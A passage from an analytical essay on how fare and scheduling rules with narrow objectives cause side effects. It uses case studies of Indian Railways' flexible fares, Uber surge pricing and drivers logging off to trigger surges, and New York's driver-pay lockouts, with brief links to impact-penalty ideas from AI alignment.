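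The lower threshold seems easy to meet. Passengers lost pay, missed meetings and stopped travelling at night for fear of being stranded, and in one four-week period they made almost 245,000 compensation claims to GTR. It is doubtful that the higher threshold was met. Northern's worst disruption lasted only two weeks, which raises its threshold to about 14 even with certainty, but its passengers also had less to gain from the new timetable after the company had removed many of the improvements.

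Delaying the new timetable nationally would have disadvantaged passengers of other train companies. Southeastern, for example, thought the timetable had improved its capacity and punctuality. Delaying only the Northern and GTR changes would have done less harm, if planners had designed the timetable so that those changes could be held back separately.

### Later timetables

Network Rail began preparing alternatives for the timetable changes of December 2018 and May 2019, and the inquiry took this as evidence that it could have done so earlier. In December 2018, the Office of Rail and Road issued a draft order requiring Network Rail to improve its timetabling, alongside the inquiry's final report (*ORR lays out timetable recommendations to improve service for passengers*, 2018). The passenger watchdog Transport Focus welcomed the demand that the industry put passengers' interests at the centre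 of timetabling decisions, and blamed the crisis on "over optimism, missed deadlines and blurred accountability" (*Office of Rail and Road Glaister timetable crisis report*, 2018).

The industry has since postponed a major timetable change several times. The new timetable for the East Coast Main Line, which links London with Yorkshire, Newcastle and Edinburgh, finally began in December 2025. Passengers went without the extra and faster trains in the meantime, so even a smooth start would not prove that each postponement was worthwhile. A better test is whether each delay gave planners and drivers time they needed or only moved the same unfinished work to a later date.

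## Indian Railways' flexible fares, from 2016

On 9 September 2016 Indian Railways, the state-owned operator, began raising fares on 142 of its fastest trains as their berths filled. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), found in its *Report No. 5 of 2018 (Railways)* that the trains earned 16% more and carried 2.7% fewer passengers in the first eleven months than in the same months a year earlier.

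Indian Railways could find this side effect without an impact measure because its reservation system counted every empty berth. Changing the objective was harder and took two and a half years.

### How the fare rises

The scheme covers Rajdhanis, which mostly run overnight to and from Delhi; Shatabdis, which run by day and have seats; and Durontos, which make few stops. Rediff's *Railways introduces surge pricing for Rajdhani, Duronto and Shatabdi trains* (2016) gives the bands at launch. The first 10% of berths sell at the base fare, and the fare then rises by 10% of the base fare for each further 10% sold. The maximum is 1.5 times the base fare in most classes and 1.4 times in air-conditioned carriages with three tiers of berths. The two most expensive classes keep fixed fares.

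For example, in a class with 100 berths, a base fare of 1,000 rupees and a cap of 1.5 times that fare, the first 50 berths sell in groups of ten at 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 rupees, which brings in 60,000 rupees. The other 50 sell at 1,500 rupees and bring in 75,000. Selling every berth therefore earns 135,000 rupees, 1.35 times the 100,000 they would earn at the base fare. But the railway needs to sell only 77 berths to earn more than 100,000 rupees, so it can earn more than it used to from a full class while leaving up to 23 berths empty.

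The old fares were slightly higher than assumed above, because Indian Railways already kept 30% of berths for late bookings, a quota called Tatkal, and charged 30% extra for them. A full train therefore earned 1.09 times its base fares. If the late bookings fall in the top bands, the new rule raises a full train's revenue by 24%, and a train has to be 83% full to earn what a full train earned under the old fares.

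### Who chose the rule

The reservation system only counts the berths sold and looks up the price. It doesn't forecast, search for a better plan, or account for how much time is left before departure. If a train is 60% sold on the day it leaves, the remaining berths are still priced at 1.5 times the base fare, whereas an airline might cut its price.

In August 2016 the Railway Board, which runs the network, considered charging more only in the busiest months, or only on trains that were consistently full. It chose instead to charge more on all the trains, whatever the demand, to help raise an extra 58 billion rupees from passengers.

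The board already had evidence that higher fares left trains emptier. In the year before the scheme, 27% of the Tatkal seats on Shatabdis went unsold. On the Suvidha holiday trains, whose fares rose in steps to as much as three times the base fare plus a late-booking charge, 65% of two-tier air-conditioned berths were empty between April and August 2016. The planners could therefore have predicted the side effect from their own records.

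French railways had earlier tried yield management, the more elaborate airline method, which uses forecasts of demand to decide how many seats to sell at each price. To introduce it, the national operator, SNCF, bought the Sabre reservation system from American Airlines in 1989, adapted it and named it Socrate. *L'achat de systèmes informatiques comme alternative au développement spécifique* (Adam and Cahen, 1998) describes queues of several hours, tickets at the wrong fare and the city of Rouen missing from the system when Socrate was introduced in 1993. Passenger traffic fell by 7% that year, though SNCF's president attributed five of those seven points to the economy and the other two to Socrate and competition from an airline. *Trains, planes and computers* (Mitev, 2004) argues that yield management fitted French railways badly because their markets and regulation differed from those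 of US airlines, and because the public saw it as an attack on a public service. Much of the chaos came from faulty data and staff who did not understand the system, so the episode is weak evidence about whether Socrate's pricing objective was wrong.

### What the audit found

| Class | Passengers | Earnings | Empty berths before | Empty berths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tier air-conditioned | −9.8% | +8.3% | 6.9% | 17.1% |
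| Three-tier air-conditioned | +0.2% | +19.0% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| Chair car | −4.9% | +15.2% | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| Sleeper, not air-conditioned | +4.4% | +25.3% | None | None |
| All | −2.7% | +16.3% | 10.1% | 15.1% |

Two-tier carriages on Rajdhanis show the arithmetic at work. They lost 12% of their passengers and still earned 6% more.

Across all the trains, earnings rose by 5.5 billion rupees and the number of passengers fell by 656,570. The average fare rose by about 267 rupees, from about 1,372. So the railway collected roughly 6.4 billion rupees more from people who still travelled, and lost about 0.9 billion from those who didn't.

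CAG criticised the scheme most strongly in three-tier carriages, because these were already profitable and their share of empty berths rose sharply. That criticism looks too strong, since the number of three-tier passengers rose slightly and the extra empty berths came from the railway adding 4% more berths. Added capacity accounts for more than half of the increase in empty berths across all classes.

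The auditors concluded that passengers had moved to slower trains and to airlines. In February 2017, the two-tier carriages of the Rajdhani from Secunderabad to Delhi were 43% full, while those of a slower train from neighbouring Hyderabad were 155% full. (Occupancy can exceed 100% because several passengers may use the same berth on different parts of a route.) But the auditors picked premium trains that were less than 75% full for this comparison and gave no figures for the slower trains before the scheme began, so it doesn't show that passengers had switched to them.

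The evidence on airlines has a similar gap. CAG checked fares on 13 routes in both directions and found that flying was cheaper than a two-tier berth in 17 to 19 of the 26 cases, depending on how far ahead the passenger booked. Between the two periods, the premium trains lost about 230,000 air-conditioned passengers on these routes and the airlines gained about 3.9 million. The airlines' gain could include every passenger the trains lost, but the airlines were clearly growing for other reasons too.

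### The ministry's defence

The railway ministry mainly answered that earnings had gone up. It also argued that airlines charge far more for late bookings, whereas its own fares follow the same bands all year and never surge. In an early reply to parliament, it said that the loss from vacant berths "cannot be quantified" because occupancy varies with the season. It added that average occupancy across all reserved accommodation had risen from 101% to 102%.

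That average doesn't help the ministry's case much, because it would barely change if passengers left a Rajdhani for a crowded express. It also suggests that overall demand for rail travel had not fallen, which makes the new fares a more likely cause of the premium trains' losses.

The argument about subsidy is better. Passengers in India paid on average about 57% of what their journeys cost in 2024–25, according to Lokmat Times, and it is reasonable to ask people in air-conditioned carriages on the fastest trains to pay more to help cover the rest. A small fall in their number might be acceptable. But the scheme brought in less than a tenth of the 58 billion rupees the board sought.

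### Thirty months to a revision

Business Standard's *Railways earns Rs 56 cr profit in flexi fare scheme* reports that the government told parliament the scheme had earned an extra 560 million rupees by 31 October 2016, less than eight weeks after it began.

The board made its first corrections on 20 December. It cut the Tatkal quota from 30% of berths to 10%, took 10% off the fare for any berth still unsold when staff drew up the first passenger list, and removed flexible fares from two short sections of Shatabdi routes, but it kept the fare bands. In July 2017 the board rejected the auditors' first findings because the data ended in February, so the auditors added five more months. A committee reviewing the scheme reported in January 2018, and CAG's report became public that July.

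At the end of October 2018 the ministry announced a larger revision, which dropped flexible fares on 15 of the emptiest trains, suspended them in the quiet months on 32 more, and lowered the cap to 1.4 times the base fare on the others. The revision was close to the two options the board had turned down in 2016. The new fares applied from 15 March 2019, according to ixigo's *Railways to Introduce Revised Flexi-fares From March 15, 2019*. Passengers could book up to 120 days ahead, which probably explains most of this final delay between the announcement and the new fares.

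Indian Railways revised the flexible fares 917 days, or about 30 months, after launching them. That was more than seven times as long as one full booking period of 120 days, which would have been enough to see the effect on most journeys.

The lower cap also did little to change the rule's incentives. CAG had recommended selling at least half of the berths at the normal fare. Indian Railways already did this on its Humsafar trains, where the fare starts rising, in steps of 10%, only after half the berths are sold. The table compares the rules, ignoring Tatkal and the slightly higher base fare on Humsafar trains.

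| Rule | Revenue of a full train, against base fares | Occupancy that earns as much as a full train at base fares |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1.5 | 1.35 | 77% |
| Cap of 1.4 | 1.30 | 79% |
| Half at the base fare, then steps up to 1.5 | 1.15 | 90% |

About 2.89 million berths on flexible-fare trains went empty between July 2019 and February 2020, according to Civilsdaily's *Flexi Fare System*. The daily average was 9% lower than in the scheme's first eleven months but 40% higher than before the scheme began. The comparison is rough because the periods cover different months and the set of trains had changed.

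Flexible fares were still in force in December 2025, when the government defended them as a way to manage demand and noted that trains with normal fares run on the same routes. They brought in only about 1.8% of passenger revenue in 2024–25, Lokmat Times reports. The government cites this as evidence that the scheme is modest, but it also means that changing the scheme would cost little. The railway also raised general fares in July 2025 and again on 26 December, according to Business Today's *Train fares rose twice in six months* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *High fares, longer journeys, delays make special trains less attractive to passengers* (2026), officials give high fares as one reason people still avoid holiday trains.

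### When revising an objective works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model an optimiser that runs down whatever its objective omits, and prove that people can prevent this loss by updating the objective. At each review, the person works out which attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource, and names those in the objective. Theorem 3 shows that any gain on that objective is also a real gain, as long as the machine stays close enough to the current state. Proposition 4 extends this to repeated reviews, as long as the machine never moves too far between them.

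The earlier airline example shows why timing matters. Flying sold and crew use started at 2 each, and recovery time and crew rest at 6 each. In that model, an attribute's value per unit of resource is 1/(2s), where s is its current level. This value was 0.25 for the first pair and 0.08 for the second, so flying and crew use were the right attributes to name in the objective at first. The values become equal when all four attributes reach 5, and the person should stop the machine then. By the time the first pair reaches 7, the whole gain is lost.

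The proof assumes that the machine wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from an omitted attribute goes into a named one. Without that assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once. India's fare rule was wasteful because when a berth left empty that somebody would have taken at the base fare, the passenger lost a trip and the railway lost a fare. Selling such berths cheaply at the last moment could have raised both revenue and passenger numbers, as long as regular customers didn't learn to wait for the discount. After the December 2016 changes, late sales of two-tier berths on Rajdhanis rose by 60% and earnings from them by 86%, though the season and the smaller Tatkal quota may explain part of that.

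The condition on speed was not met either, because the board changed the fares on all 142 trains on the same day. Starting with the fullest trains would have limited the damage while the first results came in.

The theorem also assumes that whoever revises the objective knows the value of what was left out. Indian Railways had passenger counts but put no value on a lost trip. Its own figures suggest that whether to keep flexible fares depends on that value. The scheme as a whole brought in about 8,400 rupees for each passenger it lost. When the board removed flexible fares between Bengaluru and Mysuru, passenger numbers on that section rose by about 14% and earnings fell by 23%, or roughly 680 rupees for each extra passenger. These journeys are much shorter than most and the comparison covers only a few months, but a railway that valued a trip at 1,000 rupees would have kept flexible fares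 in general and dropped them on that section.

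## Surge pricing: withheld drivers and emergency fares

Uber, the American ride-hailing company, uses software that can change fares within minutes, separately for each area of a city, whereas Indian Railways took thirty months to change its fare rule. Under *surge pricing*, fares rise automatically when ride requests exceed available drivers. Most of the evidence suggests that this improves the service. But some drivers have learned to set off a surge by logging off together, and in 2014 the software quadrupled fares in central Sydney while a gunman held hostages there.

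Uber's software raises fares without anyone approving each increase, so software is more directly responsible here than it was at Southwest or IndiGo. Managers still chose the pricing rule and can switch it off.

### From a shortage to a higher fare

*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, describes how the system worked in 2015. When an area has too few free drivers to meet demand, the software sets a multiplier on the standard fare. At a multiplier of 1.8, a $20 ride costs $36. The rider has to accept the higher price before the request goes to a driver. Uber does not publish the formula for the multiplier.

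The higher fare puts off riders who can wait or take a train. It also attracts drivers, who choose their own hours and see a map of where the surge is highest. Economists also say that the rides go to the people who value them most, though whether people pay the fare depends on what they can afford as well as on how badly they need to get home.

Hall and colleagues illustrate this with a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in March 2015. When the concert ended, up to four times as many people as usual opened the app. The multiplier peaked at 1.8, and the number of active drivers nearby about doubled. The average wait was 2.6 minutes, and the share of requests that ended in a completed trip did not fall. Hall and colleagues concede that drivers may have come because they knew a concert was ending, in which case the surge explains less of the increase in drivers.

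### Twenty-six minutes without surge

A technical fault gave better evidence when it switched off surge pricing across New York City from 1:24 to 1:50 am on 1 January 2015, one of the busiest times of the year. In the area that Hall and colleagues studied, the price multiplier dropped from 2.7 to 1. The first riders took all the available cars at the normal fare, and then the share of requests that led to a trip fell steeply. According to the study's online summary, expected waits rose to eight minutes.

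According to the paper, most riders were left without a ride, but according to the summary, 25% of requests went unfulfilled. Both can be true only if many people gave up without making a request.

The fault had nothing to do with demand, so the outage is a fairer test than comparing busy nights with quiet ones. But the fault also stopped Uber collecting data on drivers, so the study can't show whether any of them went home. The trouble may have come entirely from riders rushing to book when the price suddenly fell by almost two-thirds. The study also covers only one night, and two of its three researchers worked for Uber. The outage shows that removing a surge at the busiest hour does harm, but it is weaker evidence about a city where fares never surge and people plan accordingly.

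### The wild goose chase in numbers

The theoretical case for surge pricing rests on the "wild goose chase", in which long pickups lead to even longer ones. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl studied it using Uber's data in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (2017), and a revised version, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, appeared in 2025.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. A city has N drivers, of whom I are free. Everyone else is either driving to a pickup, which takes T minutes, or carrying a rider, which takes t minutes. The number of trips per minute is then

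Q = (N − I)/(t + T)

If free drivers are scattered at random, the pickup time T is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of free drivers, I. The table's numbers are invented. It assumes 100 drivers, 15-minute trips and a 20-minute pickup when only one driver is free.

| Free drivers | Pickup time | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 minutes | 237 |
| 16 | 5 minutes | 252 |
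| 4 | 10 minutes | 230 |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 170 |

Going from 25 free drivers to 16 helps because more drivers are busy. Sending out almost all of the remaining free drivers reduces the number of trips. With only one driver free, the city serves about a third fewer riders than with 16, and riders wait four times as long. Drivers also earn less, so some stop working, which makes the shortage worse.

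A higher fare ends the chase by reducing requests until enough drivers are free again. A company could get the same protection by charging a high fare all day, but then riders would pay it at quiet times too.

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) estimates who gains when surge pricing replaces a single fare level chosen by Uber. Total welfare rises by 2.15% of what riders spend, or 43 cents on a $20 fare. On that fare, riders gain 71 cents, while drivers lose about 20 cents and Uber's current profits fall by 10 cents. Riders at every income level benefit, and drivers who work long hours, especially women, lose the most. These figures come from a model fitted to Uber's data, not an experiment. They suggest that surge pricing is not simply a way to take more money from riders on average, but they reveal little about its effects on the worst nights.

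### A game for two drivers

If a shortage raises pay, drivers have a reason to create one. In 2017, researchers who had read more than 1,000 posts on a drivers' forum found drivers doing this openly. According to IBTimes UK's *Uber conspiracy*, one London driver told others to "stay logged off until surge" and explained, "Less supply high demand = surge."

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, worked out when this pays. In their simplest model, two drivers wait at the same place for an average of D riders, where D is between 1 and 2. With S drivers online, and S smaller than D, the fare is

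fare = base + m · (D − S)/D

where m is the largest surge the company allows. If S is at least D, riders pay only the base fare.

Each driver can stay online or briefly log off. A driver who logs off stays nearby and can log back on to take a rider at the higher fare before the software reacts. In the table, p₂, p₁ and p₀ are the fares with two, one and no drivers online.

| | Driver B stays on | Driver B logs off |
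|---|---|---|
| **Driver A stays on** | Each earns (D/2) · p₂ | A earns p₁, B earns (D − 1) · p₁ |
| **Driver A logs off** | A earns (D − 1) · p₁, B earns p₁ | Each earns (D/2) · p₀ |

If only one driver logs off, the driver who stays online is sure of a rider, and the one who logged off gets a rider only if a second one appears. If both log off, they share the riders equally at the highest fare. With a base fare of $20 and a maximum surge of $10, the average earnings are as follows.

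| Average number of riders | Both on, each | One off: the driver who stays on / the driver who logs off | Both off, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $15.00 | $23.33 / $11.67 | $22.50 |
| 1.6 | $16.00 | $23.75 / $14.25 | $24.00 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $24.44 / $19.56 | $27.00 |

With 1.5 riders, the drivers would earn more if both logged off, but each does better by staying on, whatever the other does. This prisoner's dilemma protects the riders. With 1.6 riders, a driver gains by logging off only if the other does too, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. With 1.8 riders, a driver always gains by logging off. Riders then pay $30, although no driver has left and no extra rider has arrived.

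Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers, who logged off for up to 20 minutes whenever enough others would join in. This produced a series of short evening surges. The simulation assumed that the drivers cooperated, so it shows what coordination would look like but not how often it happens.

### How to recognise an induced shortage

Because outsiders can't see how many drivers are online, Schröder and colleagues began with Reagan National Airport, near Washington, where a local television station had reported that drivers were logging off together. They calculated the surge fee by subtracting the ordinary cost of the trip, which rises in heavy traffic, from Uber's fare estimates.

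Traffic can explain why the fee stayed high during rush hours, since trips take longer and fewer drivers are free. But Schröder and colleagues also found short surges between 7 pm and 3 am, when the roads were clear. These surges came every 30 to 40 minutes, lasted about 20 minutes and reached about $10.

If passengers had caused these surges, the fee should have risen after busy arrivals. The researchers compared it with the number of seats on arriving planes and found a correlation of at most 0.31 on the evening they examined most closely and up to about 0.39 on other evenings. Uber Black, the company's premium service, had almost no surges at the airport, although a rush of passengers would probably have increased demand for it too.

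To look for the same pattern elsewhere, the researchers collected about 28 million fare estimates in June 2019 for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. For each route, they separated the small, slow price changes caused by traffic from the large, fast ones caused by surges, then measured how big the fast changes were and how much they contributed to the total. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai resembled Reagan National. Brussels and Johannesburg had no real surges, and San Francisco's airport had strong but infrequent ones.

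The evidence for induced shortages is fairly good at Reagan National, where the prices match reports about the drivers. It is weaker in the other cities, where it rests on prices alone, because surges can have other causes. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that a train can bring a crowd to a station all at once. Repeated surges might also come from honest drivers who arrive in large numbers when the fare rises and leave when it falls. The researchers say that confirming an induced shortage may require direct observations of the drivers, which Uber has.

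### Removing the reward

*Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) studies a related trick, in which drivers turn down a trip to wait for a better one. It provided the theory behind a change Uber made to drivers' pay.

Under the old system, the multiplier in force at the start of a trip applied to the whole trip. A driver who normally earns 50 cents a minute would make $32 from a 40-minute trip that started just before a 1.6 surge ended. A 10-minute trip would pay $8, and another 30 minutes of ordinary work would bring the total to $23. The driver therefore had a reason to refuse the short trip and hope for a long one. If the surge instead added a flat $7.50 to any trip, the driver would make $27.50 either way (ignoring the time between trips) and would have no reason to refuse the short one.

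The flat sum balances exactly here only because the surge is ending. In a longer surge, a driver could collect it several times by taking short trips. Garg and Nazerzadeh derive payments that account for how long surges last and make accepting every trip the most profitable strategy. They show that a flat addition comes close to these payments and gives drivers less reason to refuse trips than a multiplier does.

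Paying the surge as a flat sum removes the gain from waiting for a better trip, but not the gain from creating the surge. Garg and Nazerzadeh's model covers a single driver whose choices don't affect the surge. In the two-driver game, the surge is already a flat sum, and both drivers still log off when demand is high.

Uber also limited the surge fee at Reagan National after the television reports, so the evening surges all peaked at about the same height, but they kept happening. Schröder and colleagues warn that a cap can even encourage drivers to log off if riders are sensitive to price. In this version of the game, there are two riders on average at a base fare of $20, and each extra dollar deters 1.5% of them.

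| Maximum surge | Both on, each | One off: the driver who stays on / the driver who logs off | Both off, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $20.00 | $35.00 / $19.25 | $27.50 |
| $10 | $20.00 | $25.00 / $21.25 | $25.50 |

With a $30 maximum, a driver does better by staying logged in, because logging off drives away too many riders. With a $10 maximum, more riders remain, and a driver does better by logging off whatever the other driver does.

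Tripathy (2021), in *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, proposes two remedies aimed directly at collusion. The company can pay a bonus to drivers who stay online after a trip, which costs money and is not always worthwhile. Or it can lock drivers out for a while after they log off, so that they can't return in time to collect the surge. The lockout costs the company nothing directly, but if it lasts too long, it also punishes drivers who logged off for a break. (New York's drivers met lockouts of a different kind in 2024.)

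In Tripathy's model, collusion can also sometimes raise the company's profit, because the company takes a share of the higher fares. In those cases, an objective based on profit would give the company no reason to stop the collusion.

### The surge comes after the shortage

An impact penalty covers only the system's own actions, but here drivers cause the shortage because they expect the software to raise the fare.

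At an imaginary airport, ten riders are waiting and all ten drivers have just logged off. If the software keeps the fare at the base rate of $20, the drivers stay offline for the next few minutes.

| Policy | Riders served in the next few minutes | Total paid by riders |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the fare this time | 0 | $0 |
| Add a $10 surge | 10 | $300 |
| Never surge, so nobody logs off | 10 | $200 |

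The stepwise inaction baseline compares the second row with the first. The surge gets everybody home, so a penalty on lost options would be zero. AUP also counts gains, so it might penalise the software for ending the shortage. Neither penalty would include the extra $100 that riders pay, because that appears only in a comparison with the third row. The third row uses a different pricing rule, and drivers have already responded to the existing rule by the time the software chooses tonight's fare.

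The older inaction baseline does better if a system that never acted would have left fares fixed. But calculating it requires a model of why drivers log off. A model trained on past evenings under surge pricing might only learn that drivers tend to log off after 7 pm. It would then predict the same shortage with fixed fares, and the penalty would again miss the harm.

A designer who suspected that drivers were going offline to raise fares could test fixed fares at a few airports and count the drivers online. This would be a sensible experiment, but someone would first have to think of the trick. On nights when the shortage is real, fixed fares would also bring back the wild goose chase, in which drivers spend their time travelling to distant pickups.

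### Sydney and London Bridge

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people hurried to leave the business district, Uber's fares reached four times their earlier level, according to CNN (2014). The minimum fare was A$100, or about US$82.

Several hours into the siege, Uber's Sydney office defended the increase on Twitter, saying it would "encourage more drivers to come online" (Netimperative, 2014). The company backed down within an hour of that message, according to The Conversation's *How does Uber’s surge pricing work*. It offered free rides out of the area and refunded the higher fares. In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) explained on Uber's behalf that the surge had started automatically and called the failure to stop it at once "the wrong decision".

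On the night of 3 June 2017, three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and stabbed people nearby, killing eight. *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017) reported that one Uber rider complained of a surge multiplier of 2.1. HuffPost found that fares had more than doubled in many cases.

The first emergency calls about the London terror attack came at 10:08 pm, according to The Drive's *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Terror Attack*. Uber told Snopes that it suspended surge pricing near the attack at 10:50 pm, a few minutes after the first media reports. IBTimes UK's *'Lower than low'* reported that Uber had extended the suspension to all of central London by 11:40 pm.

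| | Sydney, 2014 | London Bridge, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported multiplier | 4 | 2.1 |
| Time to human override | Several hours into the siege, and within an hour of Uber's first public defence | 42 minutes after the first emergency calls near the attack, and 92 minutes across central London |
| Refunds | All higher fares | All fares from the affected area |

HuffPost reported that some fares seemed to stay high for up to two hours after the London attack, longer than Uber's account implies. In both cities the refunds went only to people who had taken a ride. They didn't help people who saw the price and decided to walk, who may have been in more danger than those who paid.

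Staff were more to blame in Sydney than in London. In London, the software raised fares before staff had reacted to the attack, and staff overrode it fairly soon after the first news reports. In Sydney, staff knew about the siege and defended the fares anyway, so better data would not have corrected their decision.

Uber did much the same after a bomb attack on a train at Parsons Green in London that September. It told International Business Times that it always turns off surge pricing once it knows what has happened, usually within a few minutes.

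### An attack that looks like a concert

When people flee an attack or leave a concert, ride requests rise suddenly in a small area with too few free drivers. If the pricing software receives the same numbers in both cases, it sets the same fare. A penalty calculated from those numbers can't distinguish the two events, and neither can a quantilizer, which would draw its fares from a history that includes ordinary busy nights.

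A pessimistic agent could treat every rush as a possible emergency, but it would have to be extremely cautious. Suppose one large surge in 10,000 happens during an attack. An agent that considers only the most likely explanations, up to a combined probability of 99.9%, ignores the possibility of an attack. One that goes up to 99.995% has to consider an attack every time, and might then never allow a large surge, even on New Year's Eve. As with the standby crew, the caution would also be useless unless the objective included the harm of charging frightened people.

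An emergency signal would have to reach the pricing software in time to be useful. Uber says it suspended surge pricing near London Bridge before the Metropolitan Police made its first statement, so software that waited for an official announcement would have been slower than Uber's staff. A signal based on emergency calls could have been faster, but a large city gets such calls all day, and someone would have to decide which of them should affect fares.

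Emergency caps can have the same weakness. Uber promised a cap after criticism of its fares during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and in 2014, before the Sydney siege, it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap fares during emergencies. The Conversation notes that Uber did not apply a cap in Sydney. New York's attorney general had no authority there, but even a binding promise can't take effect until somebody recognises the emergency.

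A cap that applies at all times needs no signal. With a maximum multiplier of 2, a ride that normally costs $20 would have cost $40 instead of $80 in Sydney, and $40 instead of $42 in London. The cap would also have limited fares on the New Year's Eve of the outage, when the multiplier had been 2.7, and so made a wild goose chase more likely. A maximum of 3 would not have affected fares that night but would still have cut the Sydney fare to $60.

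So a fixed cap is a crude protection whose benefit depends on its level, and it may encourage drivers to log off together. But unlike methods that try to detect emergencies, it limits the fare before anybody knows what is happening.

During an emergency, the company could also charge riders the normal fare, pay drivers the surge rate and cover the difference itself. For 1,000 rides with a normal fare of $20 and a surge rate of four times that, this would cost at most $60,000. Drivers would still have an incentive to come, but no higher fare would discourage riders who could wait, so some people in danger might find no car. A person or a signal would still have to start the subsidy.

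### Personal fares in 2026

Fares no longer depend only on local supply and demand. In June 2026, Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft quote different customers very different prices for the same ride. *Same rides, different prices* (Viviani, 2026) reported that this happens even when the customers order at the same time.

That makes both failures harder for outsiders to detect. Schröder and colleagues could compare fare estimates minute by minute because they assumed that a change in price reflected a change in traffic, demand or supply. If the price also depends on who is asking, a researcher has to separate a surge from an offer made to one customer. Riders and regulators also can't check a cap on the multiplier, such as twice the normal fare, unless they can find out what the normal fare is. A cap in dollars per mile would avoid this, but a regulator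 would have to set and update it for each city.

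## New York's driver pay formula and the lockouts of 2024

Since 2019, New York City has set a minimum that ride-hailing companies must pay drivers for each trip, and the minimum is higher when drivers spend more of their time without passengers. The rule penalizes companies for a side effect, drivers' unpaid waiting, that would otherwise cost them almost nothing. In 2024, Uber and Lyft kept the penalty down by locking drivers out of their apps, so that much of the waiting went unrecorded.

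### How waiting raises pay

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars, wrote the rule. It depends on the *utilisation rate*, the share of drivers' logged-in time that they spend carrying passengers. They spend the rest waiting for requests and driving to pickups. *Regulating TNCs* (2019) gives the original formula, which also added a bonus for shared rides:

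pay per trip = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) / utilisation rate

The commission aimed for $17.22 an hour after expenses. It considered this equivalent to the city's $15 minimum wage, since contractors pay extra payroll taxes and get no paid time off.

The formula doubles the pay for each trip if drivers carry passengers for only half their logged-in time. Work-Bites' *NYC Taxi Union Plans Strike Against Uber and Lyft to End Lockouts* gives the minimum for a 25-minute trip of 2.5 miles as $17.98 at a utilisation rate of 58%. At 53%, the same trip would pay $19.68, or 9.4% more.

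James Parrott and Michael Reich, economists who evaluated the policy for the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission in 2018, expected companies to respond by keeping drivers busier, mainly by signing up fewer new ones. They also expected more shared rides, but these fell by about 95% after the rule began, according to the commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025).

### A threshold at 53%

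The original formula used a separate rate for each company. Lyft objected that this favoured Uber, whose size kept its drivers busier. By 2024 the commission used one rate for the whole industry. If the recorded rate for a calendar year was at least 53%, the companies could use 58% in the formula the following year. If it was lower, they had to use the actual rate from March. David Do, then the commission's chair, told the City Council that this leeway was meant to discourage lockouts over small fluctuations in the rate (Do (2025), in *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do*).

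But the leeway also meant that minimum pay would jump at a threshold. The companies paid nothing extra if the rate for the year was 53%, but a rate of 52.9% would raise minimum pay by 9.6%. The industry was close to that threshold, with a rate of 53.3% in the 12 months to April 2024.

In this invented example, drivers are on the road for 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 520 of them. The last column shows the following year's minimum pay for a trip worth $10 before dividing by the utilisation rate.

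| Companies' choice | Hours without a passenger | Hours recorded as such | Recorded rate | Minimum pay next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let everyone log in | 480 | 480 | 52.0% | $19.23 |
| Lock drivers out for 20 idle hours | 480 | 460 | 53.1% | $17.24 |
| Sign up fewer drivers | 460 | 460 | 53.1% | $17.24 |

The second row assumes that locked-out drivers stay in their cars, waiting to get back in. Locking them out for 2% of their hours keeps minimum pay about 10% lower than it would otherwise be. Without the threshold, the same lockout would have lowered pay by only 2%, so the threshold made a small lockout about five times as profitable. Signing up fewer drivers saves the companies the same amount, but it also reduces the time drivers spend waiting.

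### The summer of 2024

Uber began locking drivers out in May 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024), and Lyft soon followed. Some drivers could not log back in after finishing a trip. Unlike the drivers at Reagan National Airport, who had logged off by choice to raise fares, these drivers wanted to work.

The recorded figures improved. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, said that Uber's rate rose above 60%, its highest monthly figure on record. In a letter to the mayor, the union put the industry's rate for the year to late August at 53%, just enough to avoid the pay rise (New York Taxi Workers Alliance, 2024).

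By then, city officials had dropped a threat of new pay rules after the companies agreed to restrain the lockouts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024). Under the terms given in *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do* (Do, 2024), Uber would end its lockouts by Labor Day, Lyft would raise its own utilisation rate to 50% for the year, and both would stop adding drivers. The union called the deal illegal collusion and argued that Lyft could reach 50% quickly only by locking out more drivers. Uber stopped its lockouts in early September but told drivers that the change depended on Lyft's performance.

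### What the drivers lost

The best evidence on the lockouts comes from Bloomberg News, whose data reporter describes the work in GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies' Labor Lockouts*. Over three weeks from mid-August, nearly 900 drivers sent in more than 7,300 screenshots. Reporters checked the company, date and time on each screenshot. They also collected surge prices at 83 addresses every ten minutes.

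The screenshots showed lockouts at nearly every hour of the day. Uber locked drivers out 109 times during periods when it had guaranteed them access. More than 430 lockouts happened near places where fares were surging, and in nearly half of those cases the surge then increased. This pattern is hard to reconcile with Uber's statement that it restricted access when demand was low. It doesn't prove that lockouts raised fares, since demand may have been rising anyway. The drivers were also volunteers and made up only about 1% of those registered, so the screenshots can't show how much time the average driver lost.

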